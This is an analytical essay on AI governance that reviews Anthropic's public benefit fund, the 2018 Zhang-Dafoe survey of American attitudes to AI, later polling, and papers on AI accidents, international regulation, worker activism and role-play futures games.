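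In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's valuation. If each rise is measured from the previous step, a tenfold increase in valuation could bring the fund to 15 percent.

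Of these promises, Anthropic's is the closest to the Clause, since the share given away rises with success. Anthropic cites the effect of AI on workers, the reason O'Keefe and colleagues put first, and says it might pay money directly to particular groups of people. It also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, and about half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic says that, in all, about 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good.

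| Promise | Who gives | What triggers it | How much | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (proposed) | The firm | Yearly profit above 0.1% of GWP | 1% to 50% of the profit in each bracket | Binding contract with an outside body |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Investors | Returns above a fixed multiple | Everything above the cap | Dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The company | None | About 26% of the company in 2025 | The foundation owns the shares |
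| Anthropic founders' pledge | Seven people | None | 80% of their equity | Personal pledge |
| Anthropic's fund | The company | More shares as the valuation rises | 5%, possibly more | Needs stockholders' approval; increases are up to the board |

OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to the public. This is a public policy proposal and doesn't commit OpenAI to giving anything. It is closer to the tax objection than to the Clause, because it would cover firms that hadn't volunteered.

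Anthropic's fund is weakest in its governance. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to go to an outside body that the public could hold to account, perhaps with elected managers or beneficiaries who could sue. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns, so shares placed in it haven't yet left the firm. Boston 25 News notes that, unlike an American charitable foundation, such a company doesn't have to distribute 5 percent of its assets each year and can disclose less. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Anthropic has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months. An independent board with a legal right to the shares would answer most of this criticism, at no cost to shareholders beyond what the company has already offered.

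## What Americans thought about governing AI

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an outside body, answerable to the public, to run the Windfall Clause. A survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI gives some idea of whom Americans would have trusted with a job like that. Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, designed the survey with Dafoe. In their AIES paper, they say they expect public opinion to gain influence over AI policy, as it has over immigration and trade.

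### How the survey worked

The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults online between 6 and 14 June 2018. The respondents had signed up to take surveys, so they were not a random sample of the country. YouGov kept 2,000 of them who matched a census-based sample on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers, partly by how people had voted in the 2016 presidential election.

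Each respondent saw five of the 13 AI problems, picked at random, so each problem got answers from between 738 and 807 people. Respondents read a short description of the problem and answered three questions:

- How likely is it to affect large numbers of people in the United States within ten years? The seven possible answers ran from "very unlikely" (under 5 percent) to "very likely" (over 95 percent). The averages use the middle of each band, so "20–40%" counts as 30.
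- How likely is it to affect large numbers of people around the world within ten years?
- How important is it for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully over the next ten years? The scale runs from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

Between 11 and 15 percent of respondents answered "I don't know" to the question about importance, and the researchers gave them the average score. Zhang and Dafoe publicly registered nearly all of their analysis before looking at the data, which stops researchers from trying many calculations and reporting one that looks striking by chance.

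A year before the conference, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) published the full questionnaire and results in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of more than 100 pages.

### Wide agreement on a vague idea

Eighty-two percent of respondents agreed that AI, robots or both "require careful management", and 6 percent disagreed. A third of the sample was asked about AI, a third about robots and a third about both, but the differences were too small to matter. In the European Union, which had asked the same question in 2017, 88 percent agreed. The gap comes from Americans who said they didn't know. Among people with an opinion, 93 percent agreed in both places.

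A statement like this is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify who would manage AI, what they would forbid or what it would cost. Zhang's 2019 policy brief for Brookings, *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation*, showed that Americans disagree more about particular uses. In one poll, 56 percent of Americans trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, but trust was lower among young people, Black Americans and Democrats. In another, the public split evenly over regulating the political slant of what social media algorithms recommend.

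The results for the 13 problems, in order of importance, were:

| Problem | Likely in the US | Likely worldwide | Importance (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 67% | 69% | 2.62 |
| Cyberattacks using AI | 66% | 69% | 2.59 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 62% | 2.58 |
| Surveillance | 69% | 71% | 2.56 |
| Safety of self-driving cars | 62% | 61% | 2.56 |
| Value alignment | 60% | 64% | 2.55 |
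| Bias in hiring | 60% | 62% | 2.54 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 69% | 71% | 2.53 |
| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 58% | 2.53 |
| Accuracy of medical diagnosis | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| US-China arms race | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| Unemployment | 62% | 65% | 2.50 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 58% | 2.47 |

Zhang and Dafoe name privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and fake content as the problems that Americans considered both likely and important. Fake content is on the list only because Americans rated it as likely, since seven other problems scored higher for importance. The news had covered all four heavily that spring.

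The importance ratings in the table span only 0.15 points on a three-point scale, so the exact order of the problems matters little. Ratings varied far more with the respondent's age than with the problem. Among people over 73, 85 percent called each problem very important, compared with 40 percent of those under 38. People with degrees in computer science or engineering gave lower ratings than everyone else.

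### Whom Americans trusted

The survey also asked how much confidence people had in institutions to develop AI in the public's interest, and to manage its development and use. Half had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in university researchers to develop it, compared with 49 percent for the US military and 44 percent for technology companies. Facebook did worst, with more than four in ten people saying they had no confidence in it at all. The survey took place during Facebook's Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, but Facebook had already ranked well behind other institutions in a small 2017 pilot.

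Forty-one percent of Americans had confidence in technology companies to manage AI, and only 26 percent in the federal government. The survey asked about the federal government only as a manager of AI and about the military only as a developer, so the military's 49 percent is better compared with the roughly 30 percent who had confidence in the "civilian government" as a developer.

People also trusted "tech companies" in general more than any specific company. About 42 percent had confidence in tech companies to manage AI, compared with 38 percent for Microsoft, 35 percent for Amazon, and 33 percent for Google and Apple. A politician could therefore cite the same survey as evidence that the public trusts the industry more than the government, or that two thirds of the public wouldn't trust Google to manage AI.

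In research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, people who trust the companies and regulators involved are generally more willing to accept the technology. Zhang and Dafoe, however, report that trust did not predict support for developing AI. They had not registered this analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

If the result is right, companies and governments can't expect to win support for AI just by earning trust. But the printed statistics suggest the calculation may not have included trust. It is a regression with 79 factors, which estimates how an outcome varies with each factor while holding the others constant. The researchers sorted the institutions into four types, one of which serves as the baseline, and used 19 demographic variables in their other regressions. The three remaining types, the 19 demographic variables and the 57 combinations of the two add up to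 exactly 79, without any measure of how much trust people expressed.

If this reconstruction is correct, the regression compares support for AI between people randomly assigned to rate a company and people randomly assigned to rate a university. The difference should then be about zero whatever the public thinks, so the result has no bearing on trust. The number 79 may have another explanation, and the question should stay open until someone checks the survey data.

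The researchers also planned to find out whether people distrust institutions because they feel powerless. Most respondents felt powerless in a British survey that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented at AIES in 2019.

### An accident that kills a tenth of humanity

The problem at the bottom of the table is an accident involving AI in the military, or in infrastructure such as power grids and hospital networks, that could kill a tenth of humanity. That was about 760 million people in 2018, making this by far the worst problem on the list. The much milder description of value alignment was that AI systems, while doing their jobs, might unintentionally go against their users' values, "such as physically harming people".

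Yet 56 percent called value alignment very important and only 53 percent said the same of critical failures. Zhang and Dafoe found this odd and suggest that people weighted importance by probability, so a terrible but unlikely accident ranked below a smaller but likelier harm. They recommend reading all the importance scores this way.

The survey's own numbers don't support this very well. Suppose that importance is simply likelihood multiplied by severity. Dividing importance by the likelihood in the United States then gives the severity that respondents must have had in mind:

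- Critical failures: 2.47 ÷ 0.552 = 4.47
- Value alignment: 2.55 ÷ 0.604 = 4.22

On this reading, respondents considered the deaths of 760 million people about 6 percent worse than a robot hurting somebody. Probability could explain the ranking only if they thought the catastrophe was thousands of times less likely, but they rated it 55 percent likely, compared with 60 percent for value alignment.

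Importance doesn't closely follow likelihood for the other problems either. Respondents thought autonomous weapons were the least likely of the 13 problems to affect Americans, but ranked them third in importance. Across all 13, the correlation between importance and likelihood is about 0.4 using the American figures and 0.5 using the worldwide figures, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. Without critical failures, which the explanation was meant to account for, the correlations fall to about 0.26 and 0.35.

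The researchers may still be right that people weighted importance by probability. In the likelihood question, respondents estimated how likely the "governance challenge" was to affect large numbers of people, not how likely it was that a tenth of humanity would die. A blackout that shut hospitals across Ohio would count, so a respondent could sensibly answer 55 percent and still think the mass deaths very unlikely. If respondents did weight importance by the probability of mass deaths, the survey did not measure that probability.

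At least four other explanations are possible:

- The scale has a ceiling. More than half of respondents gave every problem the top mark, and there was no way to say that one very important problem was a thousand times worse than another.
- Value alignment had a more attractive label. It appeared under the heading of making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", which few people would call unimportant.
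- Some people may have found the figure of 10 percent so far-fetched that they took the whole item less seriously.
- It may be mostly chance. The gap is 0.08 points, and its standard error is about 0.04. A gap that large would turn up roughly one time in 20 even if the public rated the two problems equally, and there are 78 pairs of problems in which to find something odd.

The ceiling and chance seem enough to explain most of the result, and neither implies that Americans had decided a global catastrophe mattered less than an everyday accident. The survey is weak evidence either way about how people value catastrophes.

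### What the conference paper left out

The January 2019 report has a chapter on human-level AI and extinction, which the AIES paper does not cover. Zhang and Dafoe defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent put the chance of it at 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, which used a stricter definition, the predicted chance reached 50 percent in 2061.

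Thirty-one percent of Americans supported developing such machines and 27 percent opposed it. Asked what the long-run effect on humanity would be, they answered:

| Expected outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

The answer that 12 percent of Americans chose covers all extremely bad outcomes, including extinction, so the figure doesn't show how many expected extinction itself. It also isn't comparable with the 9 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar outcome in 2016, because that was an average probability. If every researcher thought there was a 9 percent chance of disaster, none of them would pick disaster as the outcome they expected.

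The survey opened by asking each respondent to rate five of 15 global risks, adapted from a World Economic Forum list. A global risk meant something that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. On average, respondents thought harm from AI was 45 percent likely within ten years, which tied it with synthetic biology as the least likely risk on the list. They rated its expected impact at 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 4, and only a failure to deal with climate change scored lower.

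In 2018 Americans considered AI one of the smaller global risks of the next decade, though a third of them thought very capable AI would turn out badly. Zhang and Dafoe suggest people may have expected the harm to come later than ten years. This is plausible, and would mean the ten-year limit in the AIES questions hid some long-term worry.

The conference paper also leaves out an experiment on the kind of talk that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about. All 2,000 respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A quarter of them read nothing more. The others also read one of three messages:

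- A nationalist message, with a quotation from a leaked government memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- A warning that a race could lead to catastrophic accidents involving nuclear weapons, with a quotation from Elon Musk about a third world war.
- The same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about the dangers of AI and its potential for good.

Respondents then said whether America should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse. Forty-nine percent of the group with no message agreed, compared with 48 percent after the nationalist message, 46 percent after the Musk message and 50 percent after the Hawking message. Only the Musk message made a statistically significant difference to the average answer, and no message changed people's views on cooperating with China.

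The effect of the Musk message may well be a fluke. If a warning about nuclear accidents put people off military AI, the Hawking version should have had the same effect, because it contained the same warning. The failure of the nationalist message is weak evidence against the fear that talk of a race makes the public more hawkish. But everyone in the experiment had already read that a race was beginning, so nobody knows how they would have answered otherwise.

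### What AI researchers said

In September and October 2019, the same group put similar questions to people who had published at two leading AI conferences. The results appeared in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. About nine in ten respondents were men.

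The researchers ranked critical AI failures third out of 13 for importance, with a score of 2.57, while the public ranked them last. These results can't show that researchers worried more about catastrophe than the public did, because Zhang and colleagues had reworded the item. The researchers' version described "a multi-day regional power outage or a trillion dollar market crash" and didn't mention mass deaths. The two scores appear side by side in the same chart under the same label, so a reader who skips the questionnaire would miss the difference.

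Most of the other comparisons have similar problems:

| | Public, 2018 | Researchers, 2019 | Change in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of critical failures | 2.47 | 2.57 | A tenth of humanity dead; a blackout or market crash |
| Importance of US-China rivalry | 2.52 | 1.77 | An arms race that could turn nuclear; "competition over AI" |
| Importance of value alignment | 2.55 | 2.35 | Same heading, but researchers saw no description |
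| Trust in the US military | 1.56 | 0.73 | To develop AI; to shape advanced AI |
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.06 | 1.74 | To manage AI; to shape advanced AI |

The difference over China is the largest of the three in importance, and the new wording probably explains some of it. Another explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that researchers may think the risks are real but doubt that companies and governments can do much about them.

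The disagreement about trust is more convincing. The researchers answered a question about organisations in a position to "strongly shape" advanced AI, which might make anyone more cautious. But to explain the disagreement, that wording would have had to both lower trust in the military and raise trust in the United Nations, which seems unlikely. The military's score comes from only 56 researchers who worked in the United States, but the gap is too large for the small sample to explain. Anyone designing an institution to govern AI would have trouble pleasing both groups, because the public preferred the military and the researchers preferred international bodies.

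The survey, which ran just before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, is also relevant to the publication of risky research. Eighty-four percent of the researchers thought a general description of the methods must always be shared, but only 22 percent thought this about the trained model. Fifty-nine percent agreed that institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, presented a few months later, was closer to opinion in the field than the dispute over GPT-2 suggested.

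Sixty-eight percent of respondents in 2019 wanted AI safety to have higher priority, up from 47 percent in the 2016 survey, but the definition of AI safety had changed. In 2016 it meant reducing the risks of AI, and the examples included research on "long-term existential risks". In 2019 it meant making AI systems more robust, trustworthy and obedient to their operators, and the examples no longer included existential risk. Some of the rise may reflect a real change of mind, but some is probably because more engineers could support the new definition.

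### Asking people about something they hardly know

Many of the 2,000 Americans surveyed had only a vague idea of what AI was. When Zhang and Dafoe asked a quarter of them which products used it, 56 percent picked driverless cars, but only 36 percent picked Google Search and 28 percent picked Netflix or Amazon recommendations. People were thinking more of robots and talking machines than of the software they used every day, which may have influenced which problems they considered likely.

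Other respondents were not paying much attention. Of those asked which products used robotics, about a third did not tick "industrial robots used in manufacturing". The median respondent finished in 13 minutes, but the mean was 105 minutes, so some people evidently left the survey and returned to it later. Respondents who took an unusually short or long time ticked fewer products.

The probabilities deserve the most suspicion. Added together, the answers about global risks imply that about eight of the 15 disasters will strike within ten years, each harming at least a tenth of humanity, and few people live as if they believed that. The researchers think that respondents tended to pick the middle option, 40 to 60 percent, and warn against taking the figures literally. The AIES questions used the same scale. The 55 percent for critical failures is therefore best read as showing that respondents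 thought them somewhat less likely than data theft, and the 54 percent for human-level machines by 2028 probably also includes many answers from people who were unsure.

YouGov's online panel has some bias because the company can match its volunteers to the population on age or education, but not on everything that makes a person sign up for surveys. About one in ten respondents said they had a degree in computer science or engineering, which looks high for the country. People with such degrees worried less about AI, so the sample may slightly understate public concern.

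The survey is still useful for comparing randomly chosen groups, because careless answers and a lopsided panel affect every version of a question about equally. The finding that "AI" and "robots" get the same response is therefore solid, and the arms race experiment was worth running. Large differences, such as the one between the young and the old, are also unlikely to come from inattention. The survey is least reliable on exact percentages and on the ranking of problems whose scores differ by a few hundredths of a point, which are the results people most want to quote.

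### Opinion since ChatGPT

The best evidence that American opinion has changed comes from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by random sampling. Since 2021 it has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. In 2021, 37 percent said they were more concerned, and in 2022, 38 percent did. The share rose to 52 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and was 50 percent in 2025. The question stayed much the same, so people's feelings must have changed.

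Confidence in the government has hardly changed. In 2018, 60 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the federal government to manage AI. In August 2024, Pew found that 62 percent had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively. The two surveys used different wording and panels, but a large change in opinion is unlikely, because those differences would have had to cancel it out almost exactly.

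It is harder to tell whether distrust of companies grew. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in them was 45 percent in 2018 and 59 percent in Pew's 2024 poll. But the 2018 question was about "tech companies" managing AI, while Pew's was about American companies developing and using it responsibly. In 2018, naming a company raised the share to between 47 percent for Microsoft and 65 percent for Facebook, so the change in wording could account for most of the apparent rise.

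In 2025, another Pew poll asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Americans split almost evenly, with 44 percent saying yes and 47 percent saying no. The drop from 62 percent the year before to 47 percent probably reflects the form of the question rather than an increase in trust, because people who have "not too much" confidence in the government will still say that they trust it when the choice is between trust and distrust.

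In Gallup's 2025 poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. The 80 percent is close to the 82 percent who supported careful management in 2018, but it is more informative because Gallup's question included a tradeoff. In Pew's 2024 poll, 58 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried that it would go too far.

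In October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago, reported that most adults think AI is developing too fast. The 2018 survey had no question about speed, so it is unclear whether this view has become more common.

Respondents also know more about AI now. According to Gallup, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026. People who use a chatbot every week have something definite in mind when a pollster says "AI", which few people did in 2018. Their answers are probably more informed, but may also be about chatbots and reveal less about their views on AI in missile systems or power grids.

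A pollster could repeat the 2018 questions word for word to separate changes in opinion from changes in wording. The question on critical failures is worth splitting, so that half the sample reads about a tenth of humanity dying and the other half reads about the blackout. If the blackout version scores higher, the mention of mass death lowered the original score. If both score the same, people were probably rating system failure in general and paying little attention to the number of dead.

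## Other papers from the same circle: accidents, institutions and activism

Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans about an AI accident that kills a tenth of humanity, without explaining how it would happen. Four months before that survey, at the first AIES, Matthijs Maas tried to explain how AI accidents happen. He and other researchers in or near the Oxford and Cambridge institutes also gave AIES papers on international bodies, activism by AI workers, role-play games and the fear of intelligent machines.

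### Accidents that nobody could foresee

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) borrowed a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

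None of these faults would have been a disaster alone. Perrow thought that two properties of the plant allowed them to combine:

- Complexity. The parts affect one another in ways that the operators can't see and have to guess from the behaviour of the whole system.
- Tight coupling. There is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in.

He called the resulting accidents "normal". They may be rare, but they come from the design of the system, so more careful operators won't prevent all of them.

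Testing doesn't solve the problem because there are too many possible interactions to check. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these never matter, but the engineers don't know in advance which ones will. Adding a safety device as a 101st part creates 100 new pairs. Maas accordingly warns that automatic fail-safes and monitoring software can themselves cause accidents.

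He thinks AI fits the theory even better than nuclear power does. Neural networks are opaque, so after a failure it may be unclear whether a sensor, the training data or an attack caused it. Opacity also hides near misses. An airline can learn from two planes that almost collided, but for some AI systems nobody knows what a near miss would look like. The systems are often so fast that a person supervising them may not react in time. Companies add to the danger when they rush to meet deadlines or keep quiet about incidents for fear of revealing how their software works.

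Maas allows for exceptions. Biased software that advises judges on sentencing does harm, but courts act on its advice slowly enough for somebody to notice a pattern. In hospitals and transport, everyone wants the system to be safe, so rivals may share what they learn. Neither exception applies to war, in which opponents also feed each other's systems false data. Maas therefore worries most about a "flash war", in which competing military systems react to each other in unexpected ways and escalate a conflict.

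The name comes from flash crashes in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent at the worst point, much of it within minutes, as trading programs reacted to one another. The fall stopped after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. This short pause was enough because the traders were all using an exchange that could make them wait, but no similar institution can make two hostile armies wait.

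Of the papers in this group, Maas's comes closest to describing how a disaster would happen. He identifies the kind of system that would fail and explains why people couldn't stop it. But he covers the flash war in a single sentence, which ends at escalation and doesn't explain how a fight between programs would kill anyone. The paper lists only the law faculty at Copenhagen as his affiliation, so he wasn't yet part of the Oxford and Cambridge circle.

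Maas first warns regulators against relying on a "human in the loop", a person who has to approve what the machine does. In the 2003 Iraq War, Patriot air defences misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down, although people were nominally in charge. The human in the loop may mainly be there to take the blame. Maas would prefer to make systems slower or easier to understand, restrict them outside the settings they were designed for, get companies to share incident reports, and encourage variety in the AI that people use.

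Variety makes it more likely that at least one system will fail, which he doesn't discuss. Suppose ten power companies each use a system with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. If they all use the same system and it fails everywhere at once, the chance of losing all ten is 1 percent. If they use ten unrelated systems, the chance of losing all ten is practically zero, but the chance of losing at least one rises to almost 10 percent. Someone worried about catastrophe should accept that trade-off, but a regulator who has to answer for every blackout might not.

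Perrow's theory is hard to test, because an accident confirms it and a long run without one only means that the accident hasn't come yet. Other researchers have studied aircraft carriers and similar organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with few major accidents, and they credit training and backups. Scott Sagan, whose history of American nuclear weapons is one of Maas's main sources, found far more close calls than those researchers would expect, though none ended in a nuclear explosion. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on another tradition, system safety, for seven lessons on finding and removing the hazards of AI. System safety is a more hopeful starting point than Perrow's theory. Maas must share some of that hope, because he would have little reason to advise regulators if they could do nothing about how often accidents happen or how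 far they spread.

### One international body or many

Maas spoke in the same session as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to AIES's *Sessions (Preliminary)* (2018), the session opened with a proposal by Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith for a global regulator. According to Abel's notes, Maas said in the discussion afterwards that global regulation at an early stage risks everything on one attempt, and that if it went wrong, it would lose legitimacy and spoil later attempts.

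Two years later he helped to turn this remark into a paper. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at what other international regimes suggest about putting AI under a single body. Peter Cihon was at GovAI, Luke Kemp was at CSER, and Maas now listed GovAI as well as Copenhagen. They compare one body with many on six counts:

| Consideration | Favours | Historical case |
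|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so strong that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures that might clash with its rules |
| Cost and participation | One body | Hundreds of overlapping environmental treaties strain the budgets of poorer countries |
| Speed and brittleness | Many bodies | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
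| Breadth against depth | Many bodies | Negotiators of the Paris Agreement kept legal obligations few so that America could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping (picking the venue that suits you) | Either | Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade body towards the WTO; campaigners got a landmine ban by leaving a slow UN forum |
| Coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but it took decades |

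The worst coordination failure the paper describes involves hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol encouraged them as a replacement for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments didn't address this until the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which the paper misdates to 2015.

Cihon and colleagues compare the speed of two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The comparison is a little unfair, since the later round also dealt with services and intellectual property and created the WTO. Even so, such delays look alarming for AI. If governments had started on an AI treaty when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and kept to the pace of the Kyoto Protocol,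 the treaty would enter into force in 2030.

Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that a bad one would block better efforts and be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and suggested that the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) or a UN board should keep checking whether the various bodies contradict or help one another and whether they fill gaps.

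The historical cases come mainly from trade and the environment, where a treaty does some good even if some countries don't join. If countries responsible for 80 percent of emissions cut them by half, global emissions fall by 40 percent. This might not hold for dangerous AI. If one careless laboratory could cause a global disaster, a treaty that left out one capable country might achieve very little, so breadth would matter much more. If the danger were a flash war, a treaty between the two or three strongest military powers might be enough. The choice between breadth and depth therefore depends on how the catastrophe would happen. The paper calls AI weapons and cyberwarfare potentially catastrophic but doesn't discuss how the type of catastrophe affects this choice.

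Fragmentation has continued, as its authors expected. The main international arrangements in 2026 include:

- The OECD. Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI, which the United States blocked at the G7 in 2019. It became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, with America as a member, and merged into the OECD's work in 2024. Its studies and principles bind nobody.
- The United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly dialogue between governments. Both are limited to non-military AI and neither can make rules.
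- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Its 2024 convention on AI binds the countries that ratify it, but excludes national defence.
- A network of government AI safety institutes, which since 2024 have worked together on ways to test advanced models. China was not among the founders.

China proposed another body in 2025, a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The two leading countries disagreed so widely that a strong central regulator was very unlikely.

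The list fits the trade-off between breadth and depth quite well. The UN bodies include nearly every country but have no power, while the one binding treaty has fewer countries and excludes the military. Cihon and colleagues had written that international law didn't clearly cover AI in cyberwarfare or machines that outperform people at every task. Neither subject has a treaty, though the dialogue that America and China agreed on in September 2026 may eventually touch on both.

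Negotiations on autonomous weapons have progressed a little since 2020, when campaigners were so frustrated with the UN forum on conventional weapons that they threatened to leave it, as the campaign against landmines had done. Leaving would probably have got them a stricter text sooner, but the countries that build most of the weapons would not have joined. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that governments in the forum had agreed to start drafting rules after 13 years of discussion. They have not decided whether the rules will be binding, and America and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

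### When AI workers get their way

If governments are slow, the people who build AI might set limits themselves. Haydn Belfield of CSER studied their record from 2013 to 2019 in *Activism by the AI Community*, which he presented at the 2020 meeting. Belfield (2020) counts researchers, engineers, students and campaigners as part of this community.

His best-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After Google's part in it became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and in June the company said it wouldn't renew the contract. Google's parent company had roughly 85,000 employees, so a protest by fewer than 4 percent of them was enough to bring about that decision. In another case, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon promised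 not to develop autonomous weapons.

Belfield explains these successes in two ways. The first treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want the same policy. Nuclear scientists and strategists played this part in the run-up to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Experts tend to succeed when:

- the issue is new, uncertain and in the news
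- they can reach the people who decide
- there are respected data, and their aims fit existing institutions
- they get involved early, while the questions still look technical
- they are more united than their opponents.

The other explanation is bargaining power, which depends on how much each side would lose if they failed to agree. AI specialists were hard to replace, and some with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Google also relies on ordinary consumers, so it has to care about its reputation, while a company like Palantir, which sells to a few large clients, can ignore bad publicity for longer. However, few of the workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements not to speak publicly. But they were willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI had quit a job over a product they thought might harm society, compared with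 5 percent of technology workers generally.

In an appendix, Belfield describes military AI as a game with three players who can each say no: the government, the company's managers and its staff. He suspects that the government and the managers thought they were the only two players.

He expected the workers' influence to depend on whether they stayed united and scarce. Scarcity was hard to judge even then, because estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from 22,400 to 300,000. At Google, at least, the staff seem to have lost their veto. In 2024 the company dismissed dozens of employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Protests did not reverse either decision. AI that can do more of the engineering would weaken the staff further, because a strike hurts a company less if the work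 continues.

AI workers' most impressive use of bargaining power since 2020 was to get a chief executive reinstated. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. They were united and very hard to replace, and they had another employer waiting, as Belfield's theory requires. But the board they defeated had a legal duty to put humanity's interests before investors', and many of the employees stood to gain from a share sale that the dismissal had put in doubt. Belfield's two frameworks can explain why the employees won, but they are much less useful for predicting what workers will ask for, which matters to anyone who hopes that staff will keep AI companies safe.

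### Playing out the future

Belfield's three players also appear in a role-play game run by Shahar Avin, his colleague at CSER. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reported on more than 30 sessions with 3 to 70 participants. Ross Gruetzemacher was at Auburn University in Alabama, and James Fox was in Oxford's engineering department, not at FHI. A 2024 study of the same project by Gruetzemacher and colleagues lists CSER as one of his affiliations.

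In the early sessions, players chose their own roles and could try anything. A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. The players negotiated and then acted, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decided what happened. The later version has eight fixed roles: the president and defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and head of AI at Alphabet and at Tencent. Each organisation has a limited supply of AI talent to divide between research and products. It rolls one die for each unit of talent, and successful rolls unlock more advanced technologies. A measure called "world chaos" tracks instability.

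Avin and colleagues report that for everyone to do well, players often had to cooperate on safety and accept some limits on destabilising uses of AI. Cooperation was easier when it started early or when players saw a common threat. Yet in almost every game, players kept putting as many resources as they could into more advanced technology, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had proved risky.

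The second pattern may reflect the game setting more than how governments behave. Players want to find out what the next technology does, and no one is really harmed if it goes wrong. The first pattern depends heavily on the facilitator, who decides whether an unsafe system causes an accident. A facilitator who believes that cooperation prevents disasters will tend to run games in which it does. Avin and colleagues are aware of this problem, and after each game they hold a discussion in which players can challenge the rulings.

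They also cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only thought about it. This is a good reason to take role-play seriously, but those predictions could be checked against known outcomes. The game's instructions make forecasting even harder, because roughly one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 percent chance of happening. A game with 50 actions would contain about five of these, and if they are independent, the chance of all five actually happening is one in 100,000. The game is therefore better for practising decisions than for predicting events.

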